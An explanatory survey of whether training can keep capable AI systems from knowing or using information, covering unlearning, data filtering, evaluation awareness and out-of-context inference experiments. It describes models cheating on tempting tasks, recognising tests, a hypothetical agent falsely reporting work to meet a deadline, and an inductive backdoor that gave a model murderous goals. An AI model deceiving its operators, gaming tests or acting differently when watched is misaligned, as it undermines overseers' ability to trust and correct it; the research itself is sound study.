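# The limits of suppressing knowledge in capable AI systems through training

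## What it means to keep an AI system from knowing or using something

Knowledge suppression is any change to an AI system's training intended to stop the system from acquiring, keeping or using a piece of information, called the target knowledge. Developers may want to keep a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen more transmissible, because a malicious user could act on the explanation. They may also want to keep a system from understanding exactly how they test it, because it might then behave well only during the test. To suppress target knowledge, developers can remove the topic from the training text (data filtering), try to remove it from a finished model (unlearning), train the model to believe something false instead, or leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to use it. It is unclear how well these methods work once a system can reason well enough to work out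 the target knowledge for itself.

### Where a model's information comes from

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights set these strengths, and training adjusts them whenever the network's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a model as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The network usually learns to predict what comes next in a text, and to do that well for chemistry papers it has to learn a good deal of chemistry. Post-training then makes the model useful to people. Developers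 train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning) and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. Roughly speaking, a model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, while post-training mostly shapes how it responds.

What the model learned is in its weights, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is little like a database. It has no entry for a given fact that an engineer could find and delete. The surest way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it, but this can't target a general idea that the model has pieced together from thousands of documents.

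The second source of information is the context, the text a model can read while someone is using it. This includes the user's prompt, any attached documents, web search results and the model's own notes from earlier in a task. A model can use information in the context without having been trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had filtered hazardous biology. The models still answered questions about that subject well when given the abstract of a relevant paper.

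Inference is the third source. A model can combine pieces of information to reach a conclusion that neither its training data nor its context stated. Bogen and colleagues give a privacy example in which a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user then enters that person's address and a few demographic details, and the model makes a correct and sensitive guess about the person's health. Current systems do much of their inference in writing, in a "chain of thought" before the final answer. A model can also infer without a written trace, when it draws a conclusion from facts scattered through its training data (out-of-context inference).

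Training gives a developer direct control over a model's weights, but only indirect control over the context the model receives and the inferences it draws. Other people supply the context after training, and customers are paying in large part for the model's ability to draw inferences.

### Three targets

Researchers have studied hazardous biology more than any other target. They usually measure knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material. Knowledge of hazardous biology is precise and hard to reconstruct by reasoning alone. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, counts virology among the things that would be very hard to rediscover from scratch, even for an AI that reasons extremely well.

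Facts about a system's own testing are harder to keep from it. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) proposes that AI companies filter details of specific training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) had earlier suggested unlearning for a similar purpose in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Some of these facts are library knowledge too, since researchers publish descriptions of their tests. But a model being tested also has the test itself in its context, and may recognise it as a test. Bengio and colleagues note that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become more common.

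A system may also work out that deceiving its operators would help it finish a task. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to get a program through a set of checks by Friday, and the agent finds a flaw that would take a week to repair. It follows from the situation, without any document containing it, that a false report would meet the deadline. Roger expects that a system could probably rediscover this sort of thing, given enough time to think. Roger still recommends removing the literature on deceptive AI for systems that have no need of it, provided that someone monitors the chain of thought, where a rediscovery would presumably show.

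### Having information and using it

A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish between training a model not to fulfil harmful requests and removing the dangerous capability altogether. They call removal ideal, but say it has been technically elusive so far and might do too much damage to legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues similarly distinguish between removing the influence of data from a model and keeping content out of its outputs, and they argue that doing either one does not achieve the other.

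It is easy to lose sight of this, because most tests examine outputs. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines an ideally unlearned model by a condition that must hold for every query *x* and every item *k* of target knowledge:

Pr[ *y* ∈ *Y*(*k*) | *x*; *M*′ ] ≤ ε, with *C*(*M*′) ≈ *C*(*M*)

Here *M* is the original model, *M*′ the altered one, *y* the altered model's response and *Y*(*k*) the set of responses that would reveal *k*. The chance of a revealing response must stay below a small tolerance ε, while the model's capability on everything else, *C*, stays about the same. A model could meet this condition with every forbidden fact still in its weights, and even while acting on those facts, since it can choose a plan based on something it never states. That may not matter much for a chatbot, but it does for an agent that edits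 files and sends messages.

Evaluation awareness shows that a model can have information without using it much. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described an experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. It added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53% of runs, while that of its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. Both models were given the same information, but only the newer one changed its behaviour much. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it tentative.

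A model's behavior can also depend on how it interprets the information it has. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models for OpenAI and found that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its performance. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's objective, however, shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. Anthropic's audits try to detect when a model uses its awareness of a test by examining its internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that these readings linked Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of which way those choices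 went, or by how much. A developer who finds that one model has a piece of information and ignores it therefore learns little about whether the next model will ignore it too.

### Where suppression acts, and how information returns

The four methods leave different things behind:

| Where suppression acts | What the developer does | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Removes documents before training | Related facts and the ability to reason from them |
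| Weights | Alters a trained model so that it loses the target knowledge | The same, and often traces of the target |
| Beliefs | Trains the model to treat a false statement as true | Other facts that conflict with the false one |
| Use | Trains the model not to think about the target or act on it | The target knowledge itself |

Information can come back through traces left in the weights or through further training, and often through both together. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes, in summarizing earlier work, that a substantial amount of information may survive unlearning and that targeted training can often recover it, which is known as relearning. The information can also return without either if someone pastes the missing facts into the context or the model finds them with a search tool. A model can also infer the missing facts from what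 it still knows. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may rebuild it from harmless chemistry that it was right to keep.

### With an attacker and without one

Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is. In misuse, a person tries to get the target knowledge out of the model by clever prompting or, with access to the weights, by training it further. Misalignment includes systems that scheme against their developers, but the case that matters most for suppression doesn't have to begin with scheming. While doing its job, the system works out something its developers hoped it would never notice, without anyone trying to extract it.

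Most of the experiments involve an attacker. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) let an attacker train the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then check whether the model's accuracy on the remaining facts goes up. If it does, the remaining facts were still in the weights. The test works only if learning one group of facts doesn't help the model guess the other, and Deeb and Roger chose their data with this in mind. That choice is right for their purpose, but it excludes inference, which is the whole concern when there is no attacker. O'Brien and colleagues also test their filtered models mainly by attacking them, with up to 10,000 steps of training on the forbidden subject.

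A successful attack shows that the information was in the model and that the system might have used it unprompted, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker could not extract it with these methods. Such a failure is weak evidence about what the system could derive during a week of work on a hard problem.

The theoretical argument against suppression is that facts are connected, so a good enough reasoner can infer a missing one from those around it. There is less direct evidence for this, some of it from experiments on out-of-context inference. Evaluation awareness is a natural example, since models often notice they are being tested even with no attacker involved. But recognising a test is a fairly easy inference with plenty of clues, so it doesn't show that a model could reinvent virology.

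### What "reliably" would have to mean

An attacker picks the query most likely to work, so the tolerance ε has to hold for the worst query anyone can find, not just on average. If the weights are available for download, it also has to hold after further training. No known method guarantees this against unlimited effort, so the practical standard is how much effort and money an attack requires. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody who can run 100 steps of training can almost certainly run thousands. They are more hopeful that a scarcity of good training data will hinder attackers, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They also point out that if a model needs a search tool to find the dangerous facts, the attacker could have searched without the model. A claim that a model is reliable against misuse therefore has to specify the attacker's budget and alternatives.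 Developers can test such a claim, and Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may try much harder than the testers do.

Without an attacker, the risk builds up over ordinary work rather than through a search for the worst query, so there is no attack budget to reason about. If a system has a probability *p* of reaching the target knowledge and acting on it in any one task, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in *N* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the probability over ten thousand tasks is about 63%. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic for agents that share notes, because a conclusion one of them writes down becomes context for the others.

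The value of *p* also changes as systems improve. Roger expects them to be able to rediscover more, and thinks that removing information would help with the first very powerful systems but would not contain a radically superintelligent one. A developer therefore has to specify the level of ability up to which suppression should last. Suppression also counts as successful only if the model keeps its other capabilities, including the general reasoning skill that raises *p*.

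## Why a withheld fact can be worked out from other facts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Truth and Advantage* (2023), a lightly edited set of notes on a draft essay by Holden Karnofsky, that a capable AI will tend to work out what its developers withhold from it. He starts from the claim that an AI with a job to do can sometimes do that job better by misleading its operators. Soares stresses that retraining the AI doesn't change this, because it is a fact about the world and not about the AI.

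In Soares's account, a developer then has three options. The developer can make the fact false, so that deception would gain the AI nothing. Failing that, the developer can try to stop the AI from noticing the fact, or let the AI notice it and stop the AI from taking advantage of it.

Soares thinks making the fact false would amount to solving the whole alignment problem, presumably because only an AI that wants what its operators want would never gain from deceiving them. A developer can still make particular deceptions pointless, for instance by adding a check that a false report would fail, but nobody can do that in advance for every task. An AI might instead know the fact and not act on it, but Soares expects that to break down in much the same way as ignorance does. Soares admits offering little defence of this parallel, and takes up related points in another essay, *Deep Deceptiveness*.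 Most of the notes concern the remaining option, keeping the AI from noticing the fact.

### An AI that must not learn that the Earth is round

Soares gives the example of a developer who wants an AI never to find out that the Earth is round. This is easy while the AI is weak, since the developer can fill its training text with flat-Earth tracts. It gets harder as the AI learns more. Without defying anyone, the AI uses general techniques such as trigonometry to work out what sort of world it is in. Eventually it applies them to shadows in two Egyptian cities and calculates the planet's circumference, as Eratosthenes did in about 240 BC.

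The calculation is short. According to the American Physical Society's *June, ca. 240 B.C. Eratosthenes Measures the Earth*, Eratosthenes had heard from travellers about a well in Syene (now Aswan). At noon on the summer solstice the Sun lit up the whole bottom of the well, so it must have been directly overhead. At noon on the same date in Alexandria, to the north, an upright stick did cast a shadow, and the Sun's rays made an angle of about 7.2 degrees with the stick. The Sun is so far away that its rays reach both cities practically parallel. The difference therefore has to come from the ground: upright sticks in Alexandria and Syene point in directions 7.2 degrees apart, and if they were long enough to reach the centre of the Earth they would meet there at the same angle. Since 7.2 degrees is one fiftieth of a full circle, the 5,000 stadia between the cities must be one fiftieth of the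 way round:

5,000 × 360 / 7.2 = 250,000 stadia

Historians disagree about the length of a stadion. Using the lengths usually proposed, the result is between about 39,000 and 46,000 km. The modern figure for the Earth's circumference through the poles is 40,008 km.

Eratosthenes measured the Earth using a travellers' story about a well, the shadow of a stick, a surveyed distance and some geometry. None of these looks like a secret, so a developer who deleted every document about the shape of the Earth could easily have kept all four.

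Training adjusts a network in small steps, but Soares argues that an AI can work up to discovering that the Earth is round by improving at ordinary skills, without first forming a faint suspicion that a developer could detect and train against. The precursors are things such as a clumsy grasp of trigonometry and shadows, a rough map with Alexandria and Syene on it, and a half-formed ability to use tools from one subject in another. A developer watching for a forbidden belief would miss these, because none of them is a belief about the shape of the Earth. Training them away would ruin the AI's usefulness, and once they are all in place, the AI can combine them in a single step.

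Blocking one way to work out a fact doesn't help for long, because others remain. For example, someone can infer that the Earth is round from the shadow it casts on the Moon during a lunar eclipse, or from the way the pole star sinks towards the horizon as a traveller goes south.

The historical example is a little weaker than Soares makes it. Soares has the AI deduce both the roundness and the circumference from the shadows, whereas Eratosthenes assumed the roundness. The debunking site FlatEarth.ws, in *The Eratosthenes Experiment*, concedes that the same two shadows also fit a flat Earth with a nearby Sun, at a height of 5,000 / tan 7.2°, or about 39,600 stadia. A further measurement is needed to distinguish the two models. For example, at a place 25,000 stadia from Syene, the angle would be 36 degrees on a round Earth but only about 32 on a flat one. A developer who could limit the AI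 to those two shadows would therefore keep it from deducing that the Earth is round. In practice, an AI that reads about shadows will also read about eclipses, time zones and long-distance flights, which provide further evidence of the Earth's shape.

Soares allows for exceptions, such as an AI so narrow that it hardly needs to work out truths from hints, or a carefully chosen deployment combined with limits on what the AI models. An AI that narrow couldn't do much of what people want from AI. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Karnofsky summarised a long exchange that followed the notes. The two agreed that an AI that could help a lot with research would need new insights and would need to challenge existing paradigms. Karnofsky thought the dangers Soares described in training such an AI were possible, but much less likely than Soares did.

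### What else has to go

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reached an exact version of the problem from a different direction, that of privacy and copyright law, which can oblige a developer to remove a particular fact from a model. They write a fact as two objects and a relation, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). The facts that a model knows form its knowledge base *K*, and a set of rules *R* specifies which facts follow from which. The deductive closure, written Ω(*K*, *R*), contains *K*, plus whatever the rules add to it, plus whatever the rules add to that, until nothing new appears. Suppose that an unlearning method removes a set of facts *U*. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact *k* if *k* no longer follows from what is left:

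*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

A method that removes *k* but leaves the means of deducing it has unlearned *k* only superficially.

A family slightly larger than the one in their example shows how quickly the losses mount. Suppose a model knows the target, that Camila's child is Wyatt, along with five other facts. Three rules apply:

| Rule | Facts that give back the target |
|---|---|
| If X's husband is Y's father, Y is X's child | Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier |
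| If Y's mother is X, Y is X's child | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| If Y has a sister whose mother is X, Y is X's child | Wyatt's sister is Nora; Nora's mother is Camila |

If the developer removes only the target, any row of the table still implies it, so the developer must also remove at least one fact from every row. The fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila implies the target on its own, so it must be removed. The husband rule and the sister rule each need two facts, so removing either one is enough. Counting the target, the developer must remove four of the model's six facts, and there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to do it. Wu and colleagues call each of these sets of four a minimal deep unlearning set, because putting back any one of its facts would restore the target. All four sets block the deduction equally well, so the developer has to decide whether the model would be better off not knowing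 whom Camila married or not knowing who Wyatt's father is.

Logicians had met this choice decades earlier, while studying how a rational person should give up a belief. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985) considered someone whose beliefs include everything that follows from them, and who wants to stop believing a statement *p*. Deleting *p* isn't enough, since the remaining beliefs may imply it. The person should give up as little as possible while making sure that what remains doesn't imply *p*. There are usually several ways to do that, and choosing between them takes something other than logic, such as how firmly the person holds each belief (its "entrenchment"). Sven Ove Hansson later worked with plain lists of beliefs, which are closer to a table of facts. In Hansson's version, the person finds every minimal group of beliefs that implies *p* and gives up at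 least one belief from each. In the family above, those groups are the three rows of the table and the target itself.

### Experiments on deep unlearning

To test whether existing unlearning methods remove enough, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as birth years and jobs. They wrote 48 kinship rules and trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on the facts. They then ran four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one target at a time. They scored each method on recall, the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that it removed, and accuracy, the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. A target can have several minimal sets, so they used the one the method came closest to removing.

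No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the target, came closest. On Llama2-7b it achieved a recall of 0.75 when accuracy had to stay at 0.8 or above, and an accuracy of 0.77 when recall had to reach 0.8. Even an accuracy of 0.8 means losing a fifth of the other facts to remove one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, but removing the supporting facts as well was harder, because a single target could require the removal of more than ten facts. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs.

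Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because under the paper's definition any recall below 1 leaves at least one complete derivation of the target intact. For example, a method that removed three facts from the small family above (the target, Wyatt's mother and Wyatt's father) would score 0.75 on recall and 1 on accuracy, but the model could still connect Camila to Wyatt through Nora.

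Wu and colleagues checked which facts each model still held and applied the rules themselves, so they measured what somebody could deduce from the remaining facts. They did not test whether models of this size would make the deductions unprompted. The three more effective unlearning methods did better on the two larger models, by around 0.1 in accuracy, so unlearning did not simply get harder with scale. Wu and colleagues tentatively attribute this improvement to larger models having a better grasp of how facts are related.

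Two years later, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that deliberately targets the supporting facts. In one of the paper's examples, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from their having the same parents. The method first searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, partly by questioning the model and partly by reading related names out of its internal states. It discards chains that don't actually support the target. It then finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining chain, which computer scientists call a minimum cut. A fact has more weight the more confident the model is of it, so confidence has the same role here as entrenchment in the logic of belief.

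They tried this with five unlearning algorithms on 100 well-connected facts about Harry Potter in each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The results for one of the algorithms on Gemma show the trade-off. The forgetting score measures how much the model's knowledge of the supporting chains weakened, and the best possible score is 1.

| What the developer removes | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
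|---|---|---|---|
| The targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.78 |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.66 |
| The targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.74 |

The compromise worked better on Qwen, where the minimum cut scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on forgetting, depending on the algorithm, and left 75 to 89% of nearby answers unchanged.

A cut can only break the chains that the search finds. The search found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, while a map of the facts that Wang and colleagues compiled from the books yielded 2,794. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that missed chains are part of the reason. A developer trying to suppress a whole field of science would have far more than 200 targets.

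Other recent benchmarks instead ask questions that need the target fact as a step towards another answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. After making a model unlearn his citizenship, one can ask it in which continent he was a citizen. The paper tests six unlearning methods on three models, using questions in six logical forms. How much a model appeared to forget depended heavily on the form of the question. One method cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 64% on questions that require chaining two facts together, but by only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Another raised the same model's accuracy on the backwards questions by 44%. The method that caused the most forgetting in this model also halved its general reasoning score, while one that left reasoning almost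 intact caused little forgetting.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, found a similar unevenness with facts from the database Wikidata. On Llama-3-8B, their method scored a perfect 1.0 for forgetting on both direct and multi-step questions, but only 0.725 on reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject. A standard method they used for comparison fell from 0.635 on direct questions to 0.209 on reversed ones.

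These two benchmarks are weaker evidence for Soares's argument than they may seem. A model that still names the right continent may never have lost the citizenship, or may have learned the continent separately. Either way, it has not rebuilt a missing fact from the facts around it. Dahal and colleagues' method even trains the model to retain facts closely related to the target, some of which could be used to deduce it. A model could therefore do very well on GONE and still fail the test of deductive closure.

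### How weak hints add up

Deduction is a strict standard, and a good deal of useful inference doesn't meet it. The rule about husbands and fathers fails whenever there are stepchildren, but it still makes a good guess. Probability theory handles guesses like this. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, one starts with the prior odds that a statement is true and multiplies them by a ratio *r* for each independent piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more likely that evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false:

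odds after *n* hints = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Say that a system starts by giving some withheld fact odds of 1 to 1,000, and that each hint it comes across doubles the odds. Taken alone, no hint seems worth suppressing. After ten hints the odds have grown by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024 and are about even. After 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. The effect of removing half the hints depends on how many there were:

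| Independent hints available | Probability with all of them | Probability with half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 40 | practically 100% | 99.9% |

Removing half of the hints is very effective if there were ten, but has almost no effect if there were 40. To keep the probability below 1%, the developer can leave at most three hints, however many there were. That means removing at least 85% of them if there were 20, and 99.7% if there were 1,000.

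The same arithmetic gives some support to Soares's claim that an insight can arrive suddenly. The first seven hints raise the probability only from 0.1% to 11%, but the next six raise it to 89%. A developer monitoring the system for a confident belief would see little change for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the hints arrived at a steady rate.

Treating hints as independent is a strong assumption. Twenty articles that copy the same press release amount to roughly one hint, so there may be fewer real hints than documents. But facts can also reveal more together than they do separately. The angle of the shadow in Alexandria and the distance to Syene can be combined to find the size of the Earth, though either is nearly useless alone. Someone who scores documents one at a time for how much they reveal would therefore approve a document containing either fact.

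How much a hint helps also depends on the system reading it. Suppose three systems see the same 20 hints about a withheld fact. For the weakest, each hint raises the odds of the correct answer by a factor of only 1.1, and its confidence in that answer ends up below 1%. A better system gets a factor of 1.5 from each hint and reaches 77%. A third gets a factor of 2, the most that any system could get from these hints, and reaches 99.9%. A moderate gain in skill at reading hints could therefore undo suppression that worked well on the previous model.

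### Facts that leave traces and facts that don't

Some facts can't be worked out from other facts. A password of twelve letters and digits that a computer picked at random has about 3 × 10^21 possibilities, and the rest of the world looks the same whichever one is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in the essay *What is Evidence?* that an event is evidence about something only if the event would happen differently if that thing were different. His counterexample is a machine that beeps for both winning and losing lottery numbers. For the password, every ratio *r* is 1, so the odds stay where they started however well the system reasons. The system may still find the password in a file that somebody forgot to delete, but the developer can at least search for such files.

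A law of nature is at the other extreme, because it has consequences everywhere. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, Yudkowsky (2008) makes the same point about tangled truths as Soares, and imagines a mind studying a single pebble. He thinks the mind could work out the laws of physics and something about the planet the pebble came from, but not Earth's countries and politics, because worlds with quite different histories would contain the same pebble. One reader thought even this claimed too much, because electrical forces hold a pebble together, so a universe with a different law of gravity might contain one just like it.

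Yudkowsky also grants that many real connections are too faint to use. A penny on Earth pulls slightly on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. People can also misjudge which connections are usable. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests that a geologist might catch someone who passed off a driveway pebble as a beach pebble. He then reports that a geologist wrote in to say most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

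Hazardous procedures probably fall somewhere between the password and the law of nature. Chemistry and biology constrain them, so a system with good general knowledge can rule out most of the wrong answers, which is why Barez and colleagues worry that a model could rebuild a synthesis it had lost. But some steps are there only because somebody tried the alternatives and they failed. Nature fixes the results of such experiments, but often nobody can calculate them, and the surrounding literature may contain few hints. For example, the fact that one of 50 similar compounds survives a year in storage is closer to a password than to the shape of the Earth. This would fit Roger's judgement that virology is very hard to rediscover by reasoning, though that judgement would not apply to a system that could produce its own hints by ordering experiments or running accurate simulations. The deep unlearning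 experiments don't settle the matter, because their facts come from family trees, novels and an encyclopedic database, where short rules connect one fact to the next.

An AI's own situation leaves many more traces, which the AI encounters as it works. An AI that knows how companies ordinarily make software can guess that developers test models before release. Whether a particular task is a test may affect the wording of the request, the tidiness of the files, whether anyone answers an email, and many other details in the context, each of which can be a weak hint. Filtering documents about testing out of the training data removes some of the background that helps the AI interpret these details, but it doesn't remove the details themselves.

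Developers have some control over how easily a fact can be inferred, because they can randomise the details that matter most. If a developer randomly picks one conversation in a thousand for a person to read, the AI can't work out in advance which one it will be, but it can still work out that someone reads some of them.

Soares doesn't say how capable an AI must be before suppression fails. The AI in the example is "pretty dumb" at first and "eventually" catches on. Deductive closure doesn't set a threshold either, because it includes everything that follows from a set of facts, however long the derivation would take. For example, the secret prime numbers behind a large public encryption key follow from the key by arithmetic, but nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to find them. The argument does support the claim that, given the same facts, a better reasoner will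 recover at least as much as a worse one, and usually more. But it doesn't predict how long a given AI would take. People had sticks, shadows and wells for thousands of years before Eratosthenes used them to estimate the Earth's circumference.

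## How much current models infer beyond what they were taught

Even if a withheld fact follows logically from other facts, it takes an experiment to find out whether a particular model will infer it. The results are easy to misread because a model that states the fact may have inferred it or may have learned it directly from training data too large for anyone to check. To rule out direct learning, researchers invent facts that no earlier document could contain, or train models only on text that predates a discovery.

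### An unnamed city

Earlier experiments on out-of-context inference showed that models can act on descriptions they have read only in training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could also recover a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents. They used a city with its name removed as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on statements giving the distance between "City 50337" and known cities such as Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements revealed that.

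One distance places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A second usually narrows it down to two points, and a third determines which one is correct. The researchers made the task harder by adding noise to the distances and by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from a nearby city. The model trained on about 5,000 separate statements for each of five unknown cities. It then had to answer questions without those statements in its context and without writing out its reasoning.

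GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. It could also use the answer without being asked to name the city, putting 57% probability on the correct option when it had to pick a typical food of the city from among foods of neighbouring countries.

A leak can't explain this, because the labels were random numbers. But the model already had information about Paris, including roughly how far it is from Sydney. It inferred which familiar place matched a new label, which is easier than reconstructing something absent from its training data. If a developer had removed Paris from that data, the distances would have identified only an unnamed location.

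Another task was closer to reconstruction. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 19 simple arithmetic functions with meaningless names, showing it one input and one output at a time. It could then correctly define most of the simple functions, and in a further test it could even handle "add 883", which it is unlikely to have seen often. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It was also weak at combining functions it had learned separately, beating the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the result of another and by 20% when it had to add or subtract functions. The researchers usually set the baseline by asking the same question about the wrong function name.

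The coin task had the weakest hints. The model saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. A head raises the odds of the 80% coin by a factor of only 1.14 (0.8/0.7), and a tail raises the odds of the 70% coin by a factor of 1.5, so an average flip shifts the odds by less than 3%. The researchers calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell the coins apart with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. A developer who only asked the models directly would have missed much of what they had learned.

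GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its context instead of training it on them. They concluded that the model had probably made the inference during training rather than while answering. This is a problem for developers who rely on reading a model's chain of thought, because the inference may be complete before the model writes anything.

Treutlein and colleagues called models' ability to infer facts from hints in their training data unreliable, and thought 2024 models were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. Their training sets contained thousands of hints about one fact and little else, while hints in ordinary pretraining data are mixed with irrelevant text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

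### Working out which description fits

To infer its own situation, an AI has to connect general descriptions it has read with specific evidence in front of it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* with three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of the chatbots talking. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked for its name.

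GPT-4o could name Pangolin after examples of replies in German. It mostly failed to name the other two chatbots, Albatross and Axolotl, and was less likely to name Axolotl after vowel-heavy examples than after none. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Pangolin and Albatross came from a paper published in 2023, so the model might have read about them before the experiment. But models that had not trained on the descriptions never identified themselves as any of the three, so earlier exposure doesn't seem to explain the result.

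Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, found that models also draw such conclusions without being asked. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. On unrelated subjects, the model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single detail was enough to identify Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler persona.

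In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. No training example had contained those goals or linked them to the year. The model already knew about Hitler, the Terminator and the 19th century from pretraining, so these are again cases of recognising something familiar. Still, someone who screened the bird names or the 90 details one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

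### Combining facts without writing anything down

If a model has to write out its reasoning to combine facts, a person or another model can read that reasoning and step in. Researchers usually study whether models need to do this with two-step questions, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A correct answer given without written reasoning may still be a memory, since many documents mention both Ono and the song. To avoid such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, leave out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

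In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, with the two facts of each pair in separate documents. One pair, for example, said that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question, such as where Russ's spouse was born. On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled both facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they answered without it.

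Balesni and colleagues suspect that the cause is how a network looks things up. A network processes a question in a fixed sequence of layers, so it has to retrieve "Hay" in one layer and use it in a later one to find a birthplace, but training on separate facts has taught it only to produce "Hay" as an answer. They tried forcing the first fact of each pair into earlier layers and rewarding the network for representing the middle name internally, but neither helped.

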